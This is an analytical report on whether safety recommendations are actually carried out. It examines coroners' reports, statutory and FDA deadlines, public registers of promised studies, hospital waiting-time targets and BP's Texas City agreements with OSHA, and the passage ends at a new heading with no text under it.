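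Other replies do report changes. In a study of reports about medicines, also covered by Bremner and colleagues, the most common actions were staff training and changes to policies or procedures. These actions can be useful, and sometimes a missing procedure is the problem. But they are also among the easiest to promise and the hardest for an outsider to check. Some coroners' warnings have had wider effects. For example, the medicines regulator issued a safety bulletin after PFD reports about fatal drug reactions.

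Repeated warnings suggest that some replies did not lead to a lasting fix. A study of 710 healthcare reports from 2016 to 2019 found 36 in which the coroner mentioned writing to the same organisation again about the same or a similar concern. That is only 5%, but the true share could be higher, because a coroner would have to know about the earlier report and choose to mention it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether PFD reports prevent deaths. In *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) note that there is little evidence on how effective the reports are. Surveying recipients about what they did afterwards would help, but organisations that don't reply to coroners may not reply to surveys either. In the Australian state of Victoria, where replies to coroners are also mandatory, only 90 of 153 organisations completed a survey about the recommendations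 they had received (*What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*).

### Should silence carry a penalty?

The main argument for a penalty is that breaching a legal duty should have some legal consequence. Clyde & Co warns that without one there may be a two-tier system, in which organisations that care about their reputation reply and the rest ignore the coroner without penalty. The Barrister's *Preventing future deaths* argues that needing a list at all confirms that the system is failing. Bremner and colleagues want sanctions for failing to respond, and Bolt Burdon Kemp wants those sanctions to be criminal.

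Durran does not want coroners to have such powers. She writes that they are "judges, not regulators", and that their role rightly ends with the report. This is a good reason to keep coroners out of enforcement. A coroner who had to approve a hospital's repair plan would need engineers and inspectors, and might later hold an inquest into a death that the plan had failed to prevent.

But her argument does not rule out somebody else doing it. She acknowledges that some replies never come because there is no way to enforce them. TLT proposes an independent body that could compel replies and examine whether the promised action deals with the risk. The rail regulator already does something similar with accident investigators' recommendations.

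Clyde & Co doubts that major reform is worthwhile when so few recipients fail to reply. That seems right if the only aim is to get a reply from everyone, and the three reports on the latest list hardly justify a new criminal offence. Recipients could also easily avoid a fine for not replying by sending a short, polite letter. A fine on an NHS trust would take money away from patients.

The case for a new body is much stronger if it follows up on what recipients promise. Doing this for all 650 or so reports a year would be expensive, so the body might start with dangers that coroners have reported more than once.

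An easier step would be to publish, beside each organisation's reply, whether it proposes action and gives a completion date. A clerk could check this without judging whether the plan is any good, so coroners wouldn't have to act as regulators. An organisation that promised action without a date would stay on the list until it supplied one. Some would no doubt choose a distant date to be safe, but a bereaved family would at least know when to ask whether the work was done.

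## Do deadlines and public registers get the work done?

It is hard to establish whether completion dates make people finish sooner, because officials don't set dates at random. They tend to give early, firm dates to work that people already know how to do, which would finish early even without a date.

Suppose an inquiry makes 40 recommendations. Twenty take six months to carry out and 20 take three years, with or without a deadline. Officials set deadlines for 16 of the quick ones and four of the slow ones. The recommendations with deadlines then take 12 months on average, and those without take 30. The deadlines made no difference, but an analyst comparing the two groups would conclude that they saved an average of 18 months.

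The bias can also make deadlines look less effective than they are. Legislators may set deadlines mainly for agencies they distrust, or for rules that powerful companies oppose, and that work would probably run late under any arrangement. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) warns that the mere existence of a deadline rarely shows what Congress intended by it or what effect it had. A fair test needs to compare similar work with and without a deadline, or the same kind of work before and after its deadline changed, but few studies do either.

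### Dates that Congress sets for agencies

When Congress passes a law, it often sets a deadline for an agency to write the detailed rules. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that agencies had met about 14% of the deadlines in federal environmental statutes. Most of the deadlines fell on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose head, Lee Thomas, complained in December 1985 of "deadline gridlock". Congress and the courts had set so many deadlines that his officials had to choose which ones to try to meet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). Mastrodimos (2023) notes that a single hazardous waste law, passed in 1984, set the EPA at least 44 deadlines.

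Others have since repeated the exercise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined deadlines in the 1986 amendments to the Superfund law on contaminated land. GAO's *Clean Air Rulemaking* records the EPA's admission about the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Two think tanks that generally favour less regulation, the R Street Institute (2018) and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (*The EPA’s Dereliction of Duty*), made wider counts.

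| Deadlines counted | Share missed | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental statutes, to 1985 | About 86% | Two environmental institutes |
| Superfund amendments, due by September 1988 | 56% (35 of 62) | GAO |
| Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, to 1995 | Over 60% | EPA, reported by GAO |
| Over 1,000 Clean Air Act duties | 84%, by 4.3 years on average | Competitive Enterprise Institute |
| All federal agencies, 1995 to 2014 | More than half | R Street Institute |

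The table shows that a legally binding deadline isn't enough to ensure that an agency writes a rule on time. It can't show whether agencies have improved, because the samples overlap and the counting rules differ.

Counting missed deadlines also gives a rule three days late the same weight as one three years late. Agencies missed 35 Superfund deadlines, five of them by ten days or fewer and 22 by six months or more. By 2005 the EPA had taken almost all the actions the GAO reviewed under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, though many were late. A missed deadline may still have had an effect if the agency would otherwise have taken ten years or never started.

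*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compares federal regulatory actions with and without deadlines over about two decades, using the Unified Agenda, the US government's twice-yearly list of regulations in preparation. When agencies had a deadline, they finished modestly faster and were more likely to issue a rule without first asking the public to comment on it. Congress chose which rules got deadlines, however, so those rules may have differed from the others in ways that affected how quickly agencies finished them.

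Agencies keep court deadlines more often. The R Street Institute found that they met nearly 80% of the dates in court orders, and that the EPA and the Department of the Interior met nearly 90%. A judge can punish an agency that ignores an order, which presumably motivates agencies to comply. But many of these dates come from settlements in which the agency negotiated the schedule, often after the original deadline had passed, when it knew much better how long the remaining work would take. Better forecasting therefore probably explains some of the gap between 50% and 80%. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2014) found that lawsuits over missed deadlines have had only a limited effect on the EPA's rulemaking.

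There is a reasonable case for setting deadlines that people will often miss. A study in *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978), from ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, argues that a manager's deadline has to be tight to be useful. If staff nearly always meet it, it is too loose to show where the work is getting stuck. The study also warns that staff under a time limit may formally comply but do worse work overall.

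That argument applies better to an internal target than to a public promise. An airline might sensibly tell its engineers to fit the warning horn by June and tell the public to expect it by December. If it publishes the June date and misses it, passengers learn only that its dates are unreliable.

These studies apply most directly to regulators that have to write a rule after an accident, as the FAA does with cockpit traffic displays. They apply less to repairs, because a rulemaking agency has to consult people who object, answer them in writing and expect a lawsuit, while a company fitting an alarm mostly needs parts and labour.

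### When the drug reviewer's clock runs out

American drug reviews offer better evidence that a deadline changes behaviour, because the deadline has moved. Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for deciding on new drugs. Under a law passed that year, drug companies began paying fees for reviews, and the FDA accepted time limits that it had to meet in nine out of ten reviews. It risked losing the fees if it did badly. The limits were six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. In 1997 the 12-month limit became ten months.

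Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the likelihood that the FDA would approve a drug not yet approved. With the six-month limit in place, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. The sixth month had no such peak before the limits existed. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month when the limit was 12 months, and in the tenth after the limit changed to ten months.

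Selection of easy work can't readily explain this, because the same agency was doing the same kind of work and the pattern followed the date. It helped that the FDA controlled most of what it needed to finish and stood to lose money that paid its staff. This is rarely true of organisations that receive safety recommendations.

In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a problem if the FDA later required a "black box" warning, its most prominent kind, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons. FDA staff checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study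 Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

The first version reported a serious problem with 14% of near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs (roughly 13) and 5% of 226 others (roughly 11). A few corrections lowered the ratio from nearly five to three, and with so few drugs affected, it could easily change again.

The 2012 paper studied 337 drugs with a more careful method. It compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority and how many drugs already treated the condition.

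| Later event | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of some dosage forms | 1.5 times | Includes no difference |

The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors. Withdrawals are so rare that the second figure could be anything from a modest increase to an enormous one.

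Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm arises at the end of the review, when staff settle the label's wording and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under time limits were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed earlier. But a difficult drug may both take until the deadline to review and cause more problems afterwards, even if nobody rushed. The researchers tried to address this by matching similar drugs, and acknowledge that an observational study can't rule out every such explanation.

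In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 study, rejected the result. They wrote that the 2012 dataset contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors (things that could affect both the timing of approval and later safety). After they cleaned the data and added such factors, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

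Because there were so few withdrawals, the corrected result could be uncertain without showing that deadlines are harmless. The harm to safety is plausible but unproven. The evidence for the bunching of approvals is much stronger.

The final check is the part of an organisation's safety work most like a drug review. An inspector who has to sign off 40 aircraft by 31 March can make up lost time by testing four of them instead of ten. The reduced testing may go unnoticed for years, whereas a late sign-off is embarrassing and visible at once. So if the fitting runs late, the inspection date should move too, and the original date should stay on display.

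### The FDA's register of promised studies

The FDA also keeps one of the longest-running public registers of safety promises with deadlines, in this case made by drug companies. Trials before approval are usually too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so the FDA approves many drugs on the understanding that the company will do further studies afterwards.

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* for fiscal year 2024 distinguishes requirements, which are studies a company has a legal duty to do, from commitments, which are studies it has agreed to in writing without being legally required to. The FDA mostly had to rely on commitments until 2007, when Congress gave it the power to require studies of serious risks and to fine companies that failed to do them.

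Each study has a schedule with dates for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report. Companies report their progress every year, and the FDA assigns each study one of seven statuses.

| Status | Meaning | How the FDA groups it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Not started, and the original start date has not passed | Open, on schedule |
| Ongoing | Keeping to the original schedule or ahead of it | Open, on schedule |
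| Delayed | Behind the original schedule | Open, off schedule |
| Terminated | Ended early, with no final report yet | Open, off schedule |
| Submitted | Final report is with the FDA | Open, on schedule |
| Fulfilled | FDA has confirmed in writing that the company met its duty | Closed |
| Released | FDA has dropped the study as unfeasible or no longer useful, or the company has withdrawn the drug application | Closed |

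The FDA (2005) defined the first five in almost the same words nearly 20 years earlier, and definitions in progress reports rarely stay that stable. A company also can't close its own file, which is stricter than the Grenfell reports, where the government usually judges whether it has met its own completion tests.

The best feature of the FDA's register is that "delayed" means late against the original schedule, even when the FDA has agreed that the company needs more time, for example because it is struggling to recruit patients. The one exception is for studies in children that start with a formal deferral, as many do. If the FDA extends the deferral, the new date counts as the original one. This is re-baselining, though the FDA at least states the rule openly.

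### How late the promised studies are

On 30 September 2024, 489 of the 1,636 open requirements (30%) were off schedule. That percentage understates the delays, because the FDA counts a study as on schedule once the final report arrives, however late it was. The total also includes 616 studies whose start dates had not yet come. Excluding both groups, 59% of the remaining 835 studies were off schedule.

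Both percentages are correct. The 30% describes all of the FDA's open requirements. A patient might want to know how companies do once they are required to be working, and the 59% is closer to that.

Studies in children had the highest share of open requirements off schedule, at 41%, even though extended deadlines are treated as the original ones. The share was 25% for safety studies under the 2007 powers and 17% for studies that confirm whether a drug approved early on preliminary evidence works.

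The register also depends on companies reporting their progress to the FDA. Of 750 annual progress reports due in fiscal 2024, companies sent 78% on time and 9% late, and the FDA had not received the other 13%. When a report is missing, the FDA relies on the latest information it has, so some studies marked "ongoing" may have stopped.

Following a group of studies from the year they were set avoids most of these problems. The FDA publishes that as well.

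| Status in September 2024 of studies set in fiscal 2018 | Requirements (316) | Commitments (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Report submitted | 6% | 6% |
| Released | 20% | 13% |
| Pending or ongoing, on schedule | 15% | 2% |
| Delayed | 24% | 10% |

Companies had fulfilled about twice the share of their voluntary commitments as of their legal requirements. The two groups contain different kinds of studies, so this gap doesn't show that legal duties slow companies down. The law reserves requirements for particular purposes, such as serious risks and studies in children, and those studies are probably longer and harder to recruit for. A company can also decline to volunteer for a study it doesn't expect to finish.

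Releases from requirements also need watching. Of the 237 requirements that the FDA closed in fiscal 2024, companies had fulfilled 156 and the FDA had released them from 81. It replaced 19 of those 81 with revised requirements. Every release may have been sensible, since a study can become pointless as the science advances. But a replacement presumably comes with a new schedule, so a study that was four years behind can reappear as pending. The public database makes this hard to trace because it drops studies about a year after they close.

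### Do companies do more because the register exists?

Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 studies that the FDA had set for drug companies in 2009 and 2010 (Emery, 2017, *Many Drug Companies Fail to Conduct Timely Safety Checks on Medicines*). After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies, 25% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% had not started. FDA officials replied that the researchers had mixed requirements with commitments and ignored justified delays. They also objected to the 20% figure because it included terminated and released studies that might have begun before they ended (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). By the FDA's count, 88% of requirements were progressing on schedule in 2015.

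The objection about studies that had "not started" is fair. The one about justified delays is weaker, because a patient taking the drug lacks the information even when there is a good reason for the delay.

The FDA warns against inferring a decline from the 88% and the 70% for 2024, because the list of open studies changes every year as it adds new ones and closes old ones. Comparing groups of a similar age is safer. Companies had finished or submitted 50% of the requirements and commitments from fiscal 2018 after six to seven years, and 20% were delayed, counting the two types together as Woloshin and colleagues did. In Woloshin and colleagues' older group, 9% had missed their deadlines, according to Drug Topics. The newer group had an extra year and seems to have done slightly worse. The pandemic interrupted many clinical trials and may account for much of the difference, and the two counts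 may not define completion identically. Still, these figures show no sign that years of public tracking made companies more punctual.

Other evidence suggests that the register helps. When Congress passed the 2007 law, it also told the FDA to review its backlog of old studies every year and give each study a start date and an estimated completion date. Woloshin and colleagues, who were otherwise critical, credited the FDA with clearing much of that backlog. The FDA still reports on essentially the same group, 1,553 studies after a few corrections, so new studies can't improve the percentage cleared.

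When a drug never went on the register, companies rarely volunteered further trials for the use the FDA had first approved (Mezher, 2019, *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication*). That suggests many of the required studies would not have happened otherwise. The comparison is imperfect, because the FDA presumably had fewer questions about the drugs for which it required no studies. It also reflects the effect of asking for a study more than the effect of publishing its due date.

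More enforcement might have separated the two. Woloshin and colleagues knew of no case in which the FDA had fined a company over these studies in the ten years after it gained the power to do so. Mezher searched the FDA's warning letters since 2012 and found one on the subject, sent to Merck Sharp and Dohme over a missed milestone for a study of two diabetes drugs. The FDA said it prefers to give companies a chance to correct the problem first. That is reasonable for a first offence, but after a decade without a known fine, companies have little reason to expect one.

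In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs that receive accelerated approval. The FDA grants this approval on preliminary evidence, such as shrinking tumours, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. It can now require the confirming study to be under way before it approves the drug, and can set conditions that include enrolment targets and milestones. Companies must report progress about every six months instead of every year. Congress also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, and made it a violation not to pursue the study with due diligence.

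The first of these powers seems the most useful, because it applies before approval, when the company still needs something from the regulator. Once the drug is on sale, the company already has its revenue, and withdrawing the drug would hurt patients who depend on it. Regulators in other fields could do the same by requiring organisations to start safety work before they receive a licence. It is too early to credit the law with the 17% figure for these studies, many of which the FDA required before the law passed.

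### Waiting-time targets in England and Scotland

Hospital waiting times have little in common with accident recommendations, but the evidence on them includes a comparison group of similar organisations without the policy, which the drug register lacks. From 2000 the English health service limited how long patients could wait for planned treatment, lowering the limit from 18 months to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's performance and rated hospitals from zero to three stars. Managers of badly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. Scotland had a similar health service but didn't adopt the same mixture of publicity and threats.

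Carol Propper and colleagues compared England and Scotland before and after the change. In *Did ‘Targets and Terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), they concluded that the policy had shortened waits. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), they also compared English hospitals that were further from meeting the targets with those that were closer. They found no sign that hospitals had shifted effort away from less closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health. This is probably the best evidence in this area that dated targets can get work done, because Scotland shows roughly what would have happened without them.

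Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood were less reassured in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). They accepted that reported performance had improved a great deal, but gave examples of how some of the improvement came from gaming the targets. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to just under the limit. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside to delay the start of the four hours.

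In the most serious example, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling or delaying over 1,000 follow-up appointments a month, because no target covered those. A consultant there told MPs that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result.

Propper and colleagues and Bevan and Hood could both be right, since the first finding is about the average hospital and the second is about Bristol. Harm to 25 people at one clinic wouldn't show up in national averages, and safety duties mostly concern that kind of rare, concentrated harm.

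The English policy should transfer best to safety work that is frequent and easy to count, such as overdue inspections or untested fire alarms. A hospital treats thousands of patients, so its managers can use one month's figures to do better the next, but an organisation usually carries out a safety recommendation only once. It is also easier to tell whether a patient has had an operation than whether an alarm would wake everyone in the building.

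The risk of gaming transfers more readily. An airline with a public date for its new horns might free hangar space by postponing routine maintenance, which has no public date. Whoever enforces the deadline should therefore ask each quarter what the organisation has postponed to meet it. Checking a random sample of records would also make falsifying them riskier, and would cost much less than checking every one.

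### Experiments on watching progress

True experiments on this subject come mainly from psychology. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues, in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (2016), combined the results of 138 studies, which had nearly 20,000 participants in total. In each study, researchers randomly assigned some people to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress towards a goal, such as losing weight or lowering their blood pressure, and compared them with people without one.

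The programmes made people monitor themselves far more often, and they did better at reaching their goals. The average effect was 0.4 standard deviations, so a typical person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when people physically recorded their results, and when they reported them to somebody or made them public.

Random assignment deals with the problem of easy goals getting early dates, so there is little doubt that monitoring helped these people. It is less clear how far this result applies to organisations. Someone who weighs themselves every morning set the goal, does the work and sees the result. In a housing association, the board accepts the recommendation, a contractor replaces the fire doors and a clerk writes the progress report, so the clerk can track the work accurately without speeding it up.

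Monitoring is more likely to help if the figures go to the person who can move staff or money. At the housing association, the finance director could be required to sign a monthly count of the doors fitted before approving any other building work.

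## How can a recommendation be closed while the hazard remains?

Organisations often close a safety recommendation before the fix is in place and working, for example when they approve a plan or take delivery of equipment. They can usually do so without lying. Even a monthly count of fitted fire doors helps residents only if the doors would hold back a fire. By its own count, the oil company BP had completed about 660 safety actions at its Texas City refinery by September 2009. Five weeks later, federal inspectors issued 270 notices for work they said the company had not done.

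### Ways to finish on paper

The airline in the invented cargo-door case had to fit a warning horn to 40 aircraft. It could have declared the recommendation complete in any of these ways.

| Route | The airline closes the item when | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Its board agrees to fit the horns | All of the work |
| Plan | Its engineers approve a fitting schedule | All 40 aircraft |
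| Guidance | It sends pilots a bulletin about checking latches | All 40 aircraft |
| Narrowing | It has fitted the 25 aircraft it expects to keep | 15 aircraft that still carry passengers |
| Merging | It moves the horns into a wider cockpit programme | Whatever the programme later drops |
| Early reporting | Its fitters say the last horn is in | The test that finds two horns nobody can hear |

It is fairly easy to catch a recommendation that was closed because the recipient accepted it or submitted a plan, since anyone can ask to see the recommended horn. Closure based on guidance is harder to judge because guidance is sometimes the right remedy. If pilots didn't know that a door could be shut but unlatched, a bulletin might solve most of the problem, but it would do much less for a tired pilot who knows the rule and forgets to follow it.

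Narrowing a recommendation or merging it into a wider programme changes the task before anyone closes it, so the final report can be accurate and still mislead. Narrowing can be sensible if the airline is about to retire the other 15 aircraft, and merging can be sensible if one team can do all the cockpit work more cheaply. But if the work is merged, the horns still need their own line in the progress report, or nobody will notice if the wider programme runs out of money before reaching them.

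Early reporting is often honest. The fitters heard the horn in a quiet hangar and had no reason to doubt it.

Hospitals are under particular pressure to close items on paper because some receive hundreds, the HSSIB study found. Suppose a safety manager has 80 open items, including one to make sure staff check the position of feeding tubes before use. She can write a policy and email it to every ward in an afternoon. Finding out whether the night staff on 30 wards follow it would take weeks, and the other 79 items would wait. If her managers ask only how many items are still open, she has little reason to visit the wards.

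### The agreement BP signed in 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a processing unit when a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The pressure relief devices opened and sent the liquid into a drum and stack that vented straight into the air. The drum and stack also overfilled, and the escaping liquid and gas exploded, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The explosion killed 15 contract workers and injured at least 170 other people.

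That September BP reached a settlement with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. BP paid $21.4 million, then OSHA's largest penalty. The *Settlement Agreement* also required BP to hire outside experts to audit how the whole refinery prevented fires, explosions and chemical releases. The experts were to report four times over two years and put the most imminent dangers first. BP had 30 days after each report to say what it would do, and had to implement "all feasible recommendations".

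Many of the terms were strong. BP gave up its right to contest the citations, and OSHA could inspect the work and enforce the agreement in court. If BP failed to carry out a measure, OSHA could treat that as a failure to abate, the term for leaving a cited hazard uncorrected. The maximum penalty at the time was $7,000 a day for each violation.

The agreement was much weaker on how the work would end. It set no separate completion date for the experts' recommendations and expired after four years. One clause deemed the refinery-wide measures "abated" once BP notified OSHA that the experts had completed their work. Read literally, this clause would let BP close the hazards described in a consultant's final report without fixing them. OSHA did not accept that reading in 2009, and BP had separately promised to implement the recommendations.

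The citations were a poor guide to how much work remained. The longest had 301 items, and the agreement treated 288 of them (96%) as already dealt with when BP signed. BP had shut down the unit that exploded and taken its stack out of service, which settled 115 items. It had also moved contractors' trailers and their electrical equipment away from the process units, which settled the other 173.

These were real improvements, and moving people away from a hazard is one of the best things a company can do quickly. But one relocation counted as 173 items, while the agreement listed the refinery-wide audit and everything that might follow from it beside one item. Anyone tracking the citation by its item count would have thought the work was almost done before the experts had started.

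### What the inspectors found in 2009

In June 2006 the outside auditor recommended that BP adopt an industry standard for safety-instrumented systems, which are automatic emergency controls that detect dangerous conditions in a process and return it to a safe state. The recommendation was closely related to the original accident, since OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* lists preventing a vessel from overfilling as one thing a protective layer can do.

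OSHA inspected the refinery 17 times in four years, but it began a comprehensive check of the agreement only on 4 May 2009, less than five months before the agreement expired. In August it warned BP that anything still uncorrected by 23 September could count as a failure to abate, according to Claims Journal (2009). BP petitioned to modify some of the dates on 21 September, the day before the agreement expired. OSHA refused in October and two weeks later proposed $87.4 million in penalties, which its *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* breaks down as follows.

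| Finding | Number | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of pressure relief not done | 28 | $5.9 million |
| Standard for automatic safety controls not implemented | 242 | $50.8 million |
| New violations: deficient pressure relief devices | 411 | $28.8 million |
| New violations: procedures without operating limits | 28 | $2.0 million |

Only the 270 findings in the top two rows concerned the 2005 agreement.

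A BP spokesman told the Associated Press in September, "We believe we are in full compliance with our commitments" (Lozano, 2009). The refinery's manager repeated the claim after OSHA announced the penalties, according to World Oil's *BP fined record $87 million in Texas City blast aftermath* (2009). BP (2012) later said its petition had sought to clarify the obligations and dates for only five actions, on relief valves and safety controls, out of about 660.

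By its own count, BP had done 99% of the work even if all five actions were unfinished. OSHA counted each instance separately, so a few of BP's actions counted as 270 failures. BP had spent more than $1 billion on the refinery's safety and infrastructure since 2005. Neither the percentage nor the number of failures measures danger, and the unfinished work included some of the main engineering protections against another disaster.

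BP's position on the valves had some basis, because OSHA and BP disagreed about what an adequate valve was. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel reaches a set level, but pressure drops along the pipe leading to the valve. If the drop is too large, the valve may open and close rapidly instead of relieving the vessel properly. OSHA maintained that a drop above 3% of the set pressure broke its rules, while BP argued that a drop of up to 5% did not. OSHA would therefore treat a 4% drop as a violation, while BP would consider it acceptable.

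That dispute does not explain most of the notices, which concerned automatic controls. BP had received the recommendation on those controls more than three years earlier. If BP thought it was entitled to more time, it should have asked long before the last full day of the agreement.

OSHA's count also contained mistakes. According to its *BP History Fact Sheet*, government lawyers found that a clerical error had duplicated 29 of the 270 notices. Each notice carried a penalty of $210,000 ($7,000 a day for 30 days), so removing the duplicates left 241 notices and reduced the total from $56.7 million to $50.6 million.

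Four more workers died at the refinery between the settlement and the 2009 inspection. One was killed when the top of a pressure vessel blew off in January 2008, and OSHA issued BP four citations under its process safety rules. The other three died in accidents involving a lift, an electrical circuit and a front-end loader. These deaths don't show that the unfinished items killed anyone, but they do suggest that the refinery had not fixed its safety problems.

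### The second agreement

In August 2010 BP agreed to pay the full $50.6 million and set aside $500 million for the work. It denied wrongdoing, saying the payment "does not mean that BP violated our previous agreement", according to ProPublica's *BP agrees to pay 50 million for earlier Texas City problems*. ProPublica calculated that even the original $87 million equalled only about 31 hours of BP's profit. The fine probably mattered less than the new terms, which were much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

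| | 2005 agreement | 2010 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | No separate completion date for the experts' recommendations | Schedules for each part of the work |
| Proof of completion | Mostly BP's notices and letters, with documents where required | Five separate certifications, with documents |
| Checks | OSHA could inspect | Independent experts sampled the work, and OSHA could inspect |
| Progress reports from BP | Injury logs and incident reports every six months | Quarterly reports on the repairs, with reasons for delay |
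| Refinery manager's pay | No link | Deadlines given "significant weight" |

Under OSHA's *Stipulation and Agreement* (2010), BP also had to protect workers while they waited for permanent repairs. Engineers rated each hazard by how many "credits" of extra protection it needed. One credit made an accident ten times less likely or reduced its consequences to a similar degree, so a hazard that needed three credits required roughly a thousandfold reduction in risk. BP had to start acting on any such hazard within 72 hours, and within 90 days it had to reduce the risk enough that the hazard needed no more than two credits. If it couldn't, it had to shut the process down unless OSHA accepted another plan.

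The independent experts checked a random 10% of most completed work, but had to check the protections for every hazard that needed three or more credits. BP nominated and paid these experts, which is an obvious weakness. Under the agreement, they also had to give "due deference" to the company's reasonable judgements. However, OSHA could object to the nominees and kept the final decision on whether BP had corrected the hazards.

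BP announced that it had completed the agreement on schedule on 12 March 2012 and had met or exceeded all its commitments. But OSHA had explained in 2010 that many of the dates for installing equipment would fall after that day, because BP could do the work safely only when it shut units for maintenance. BP could therefore complete the agreement before it had installed all the permanent equipment. This schedule was reasonable given the interim protections, but readers of BP's announcement would not learn that some equipment might still be missing.

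In July 2012 BP settled 409 of the other 439 citations for $13 million. Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, said nothing at the refinery was by then "imminently dangerous" to workers or the community (Hydrocarbon Processing's *BP to pay 13mn to settle most Texas City refinery safety violations* (2012)). A regulator's judgement of the danger is more useful than either side's count of finished items, although a refinery can be free of imminent danger and still need many repairs.

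### A monitor who reported to the board

BP had also followed the CSB's advice to set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker. In January 2007 the Baker panel criticised how BP followed up safety problems at its American refineries. According to the US Department of Energy (2007), the company had failed to track deficiencies until they were fixed, and information about individual refineries got lost as staff combined it into reports for senior management. An executive could presumably see a respectable company-wide average without learning that one refinery was badly behind.

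The panel's remedy was an independent monitor who would report to BP's board every year for at least five years (Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* reprints the recommendation). That May the board appointed L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, to follow progress at all five of BP's US refineries (BP, 2007). Wilson knew what the panel had meant, and he could tell the directors things that averages in the normal reports might have hidden. But the board that received the recommendations also appointed him to check on them, so his work was no substitute for a regulator's inspection.

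Wilson was monitoring the panel's recommendations, while different experts audited the refinery under the OSHA agreement. BP had two sets of outside experts by 2007, yet in September 2009 it and OSHA disagreed about what it had promised. More oversight does not help much if the parties have never agreed on what counts as finished.

### What better closure would cost

The easiest remedy is to write the completion test when issuing the recommendation. If OSHA and BP had written a limit for pressure loss into the 2005 agreement, they would have argued about 3% and 5% at the start, with four years left to fix the valves. For the airline, the test might be that a pilot wearing a headset can hear the horn with the engines running, in every aircraft an inspector chooses.

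A test written too early can require the wrong device, so it is better to describe the result the device should achieve. An airline that fitted throttle locks instead of horns could then still pass. If the test later proves unsuitable, the investigators can change it, provided they publish the old version and the reason for the change.

Inspecting a sample of repairs costs more than inspecting none, but far less than inspecting them all. Suppose a refinery marks 200 repairs as complete and an inspector checks 20 of them at random.

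| Repairs that are actually faulty | Chance that the inspector finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 of 200 | 10% |
| 10 of 200 | 66% |
| 40 of 200 | Over 99% |

A 10% sample is a good way to find an organisation that routinely closes work too soon, but it will usually miss a single bad repair, so the 2010 agreement was right to require a full check of the worst hazards. The inspector also has to choose the sample, because a manager would naturally choose the best work. In government, auditors can do this job. The Australian National Audit Office, for example, has checked recommendations that departments had recorded as implemented.

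A later check of warnings and near misses, which are more common than accidents, would show whether the change works in practice. Six months after fitting the last horn, the airline could count how often the horns had sounded and whether the crews had stopped. The hospital could send someone to watch a few tube checks at night. The main drawback is that the file stays open longer, which seems unfair to an organisation that has done everything it promised. Investigators could deal with that by recording the item as "implemented, effect not yet checked".

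All these checks take staff time, so they are practical only if the list of recommendations is short. With a limit, investigators would have to decide what matters most, and the hospital manager with 80 open items would have fewer to handle. But a strict limit could leave out a hazard that later kills someone, and investigators would be tempted to pack several requests into one recommendation. The Baker panel, for example, made only ten recommendations but attached a commentary that the Department of Energy calls integral to carrying them out.

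Ranking recommendations is probably better than setting a fixed limit. BP's experts had to put the most imminent hazards first, and other investigators could do the same, then reserve inspections and later checks for the top few items. The rest would get a lighter check, and some would no doubt be closed too soon, but that would do less harm than checking 80 items equally badly.

### Closing items that no longer make sense

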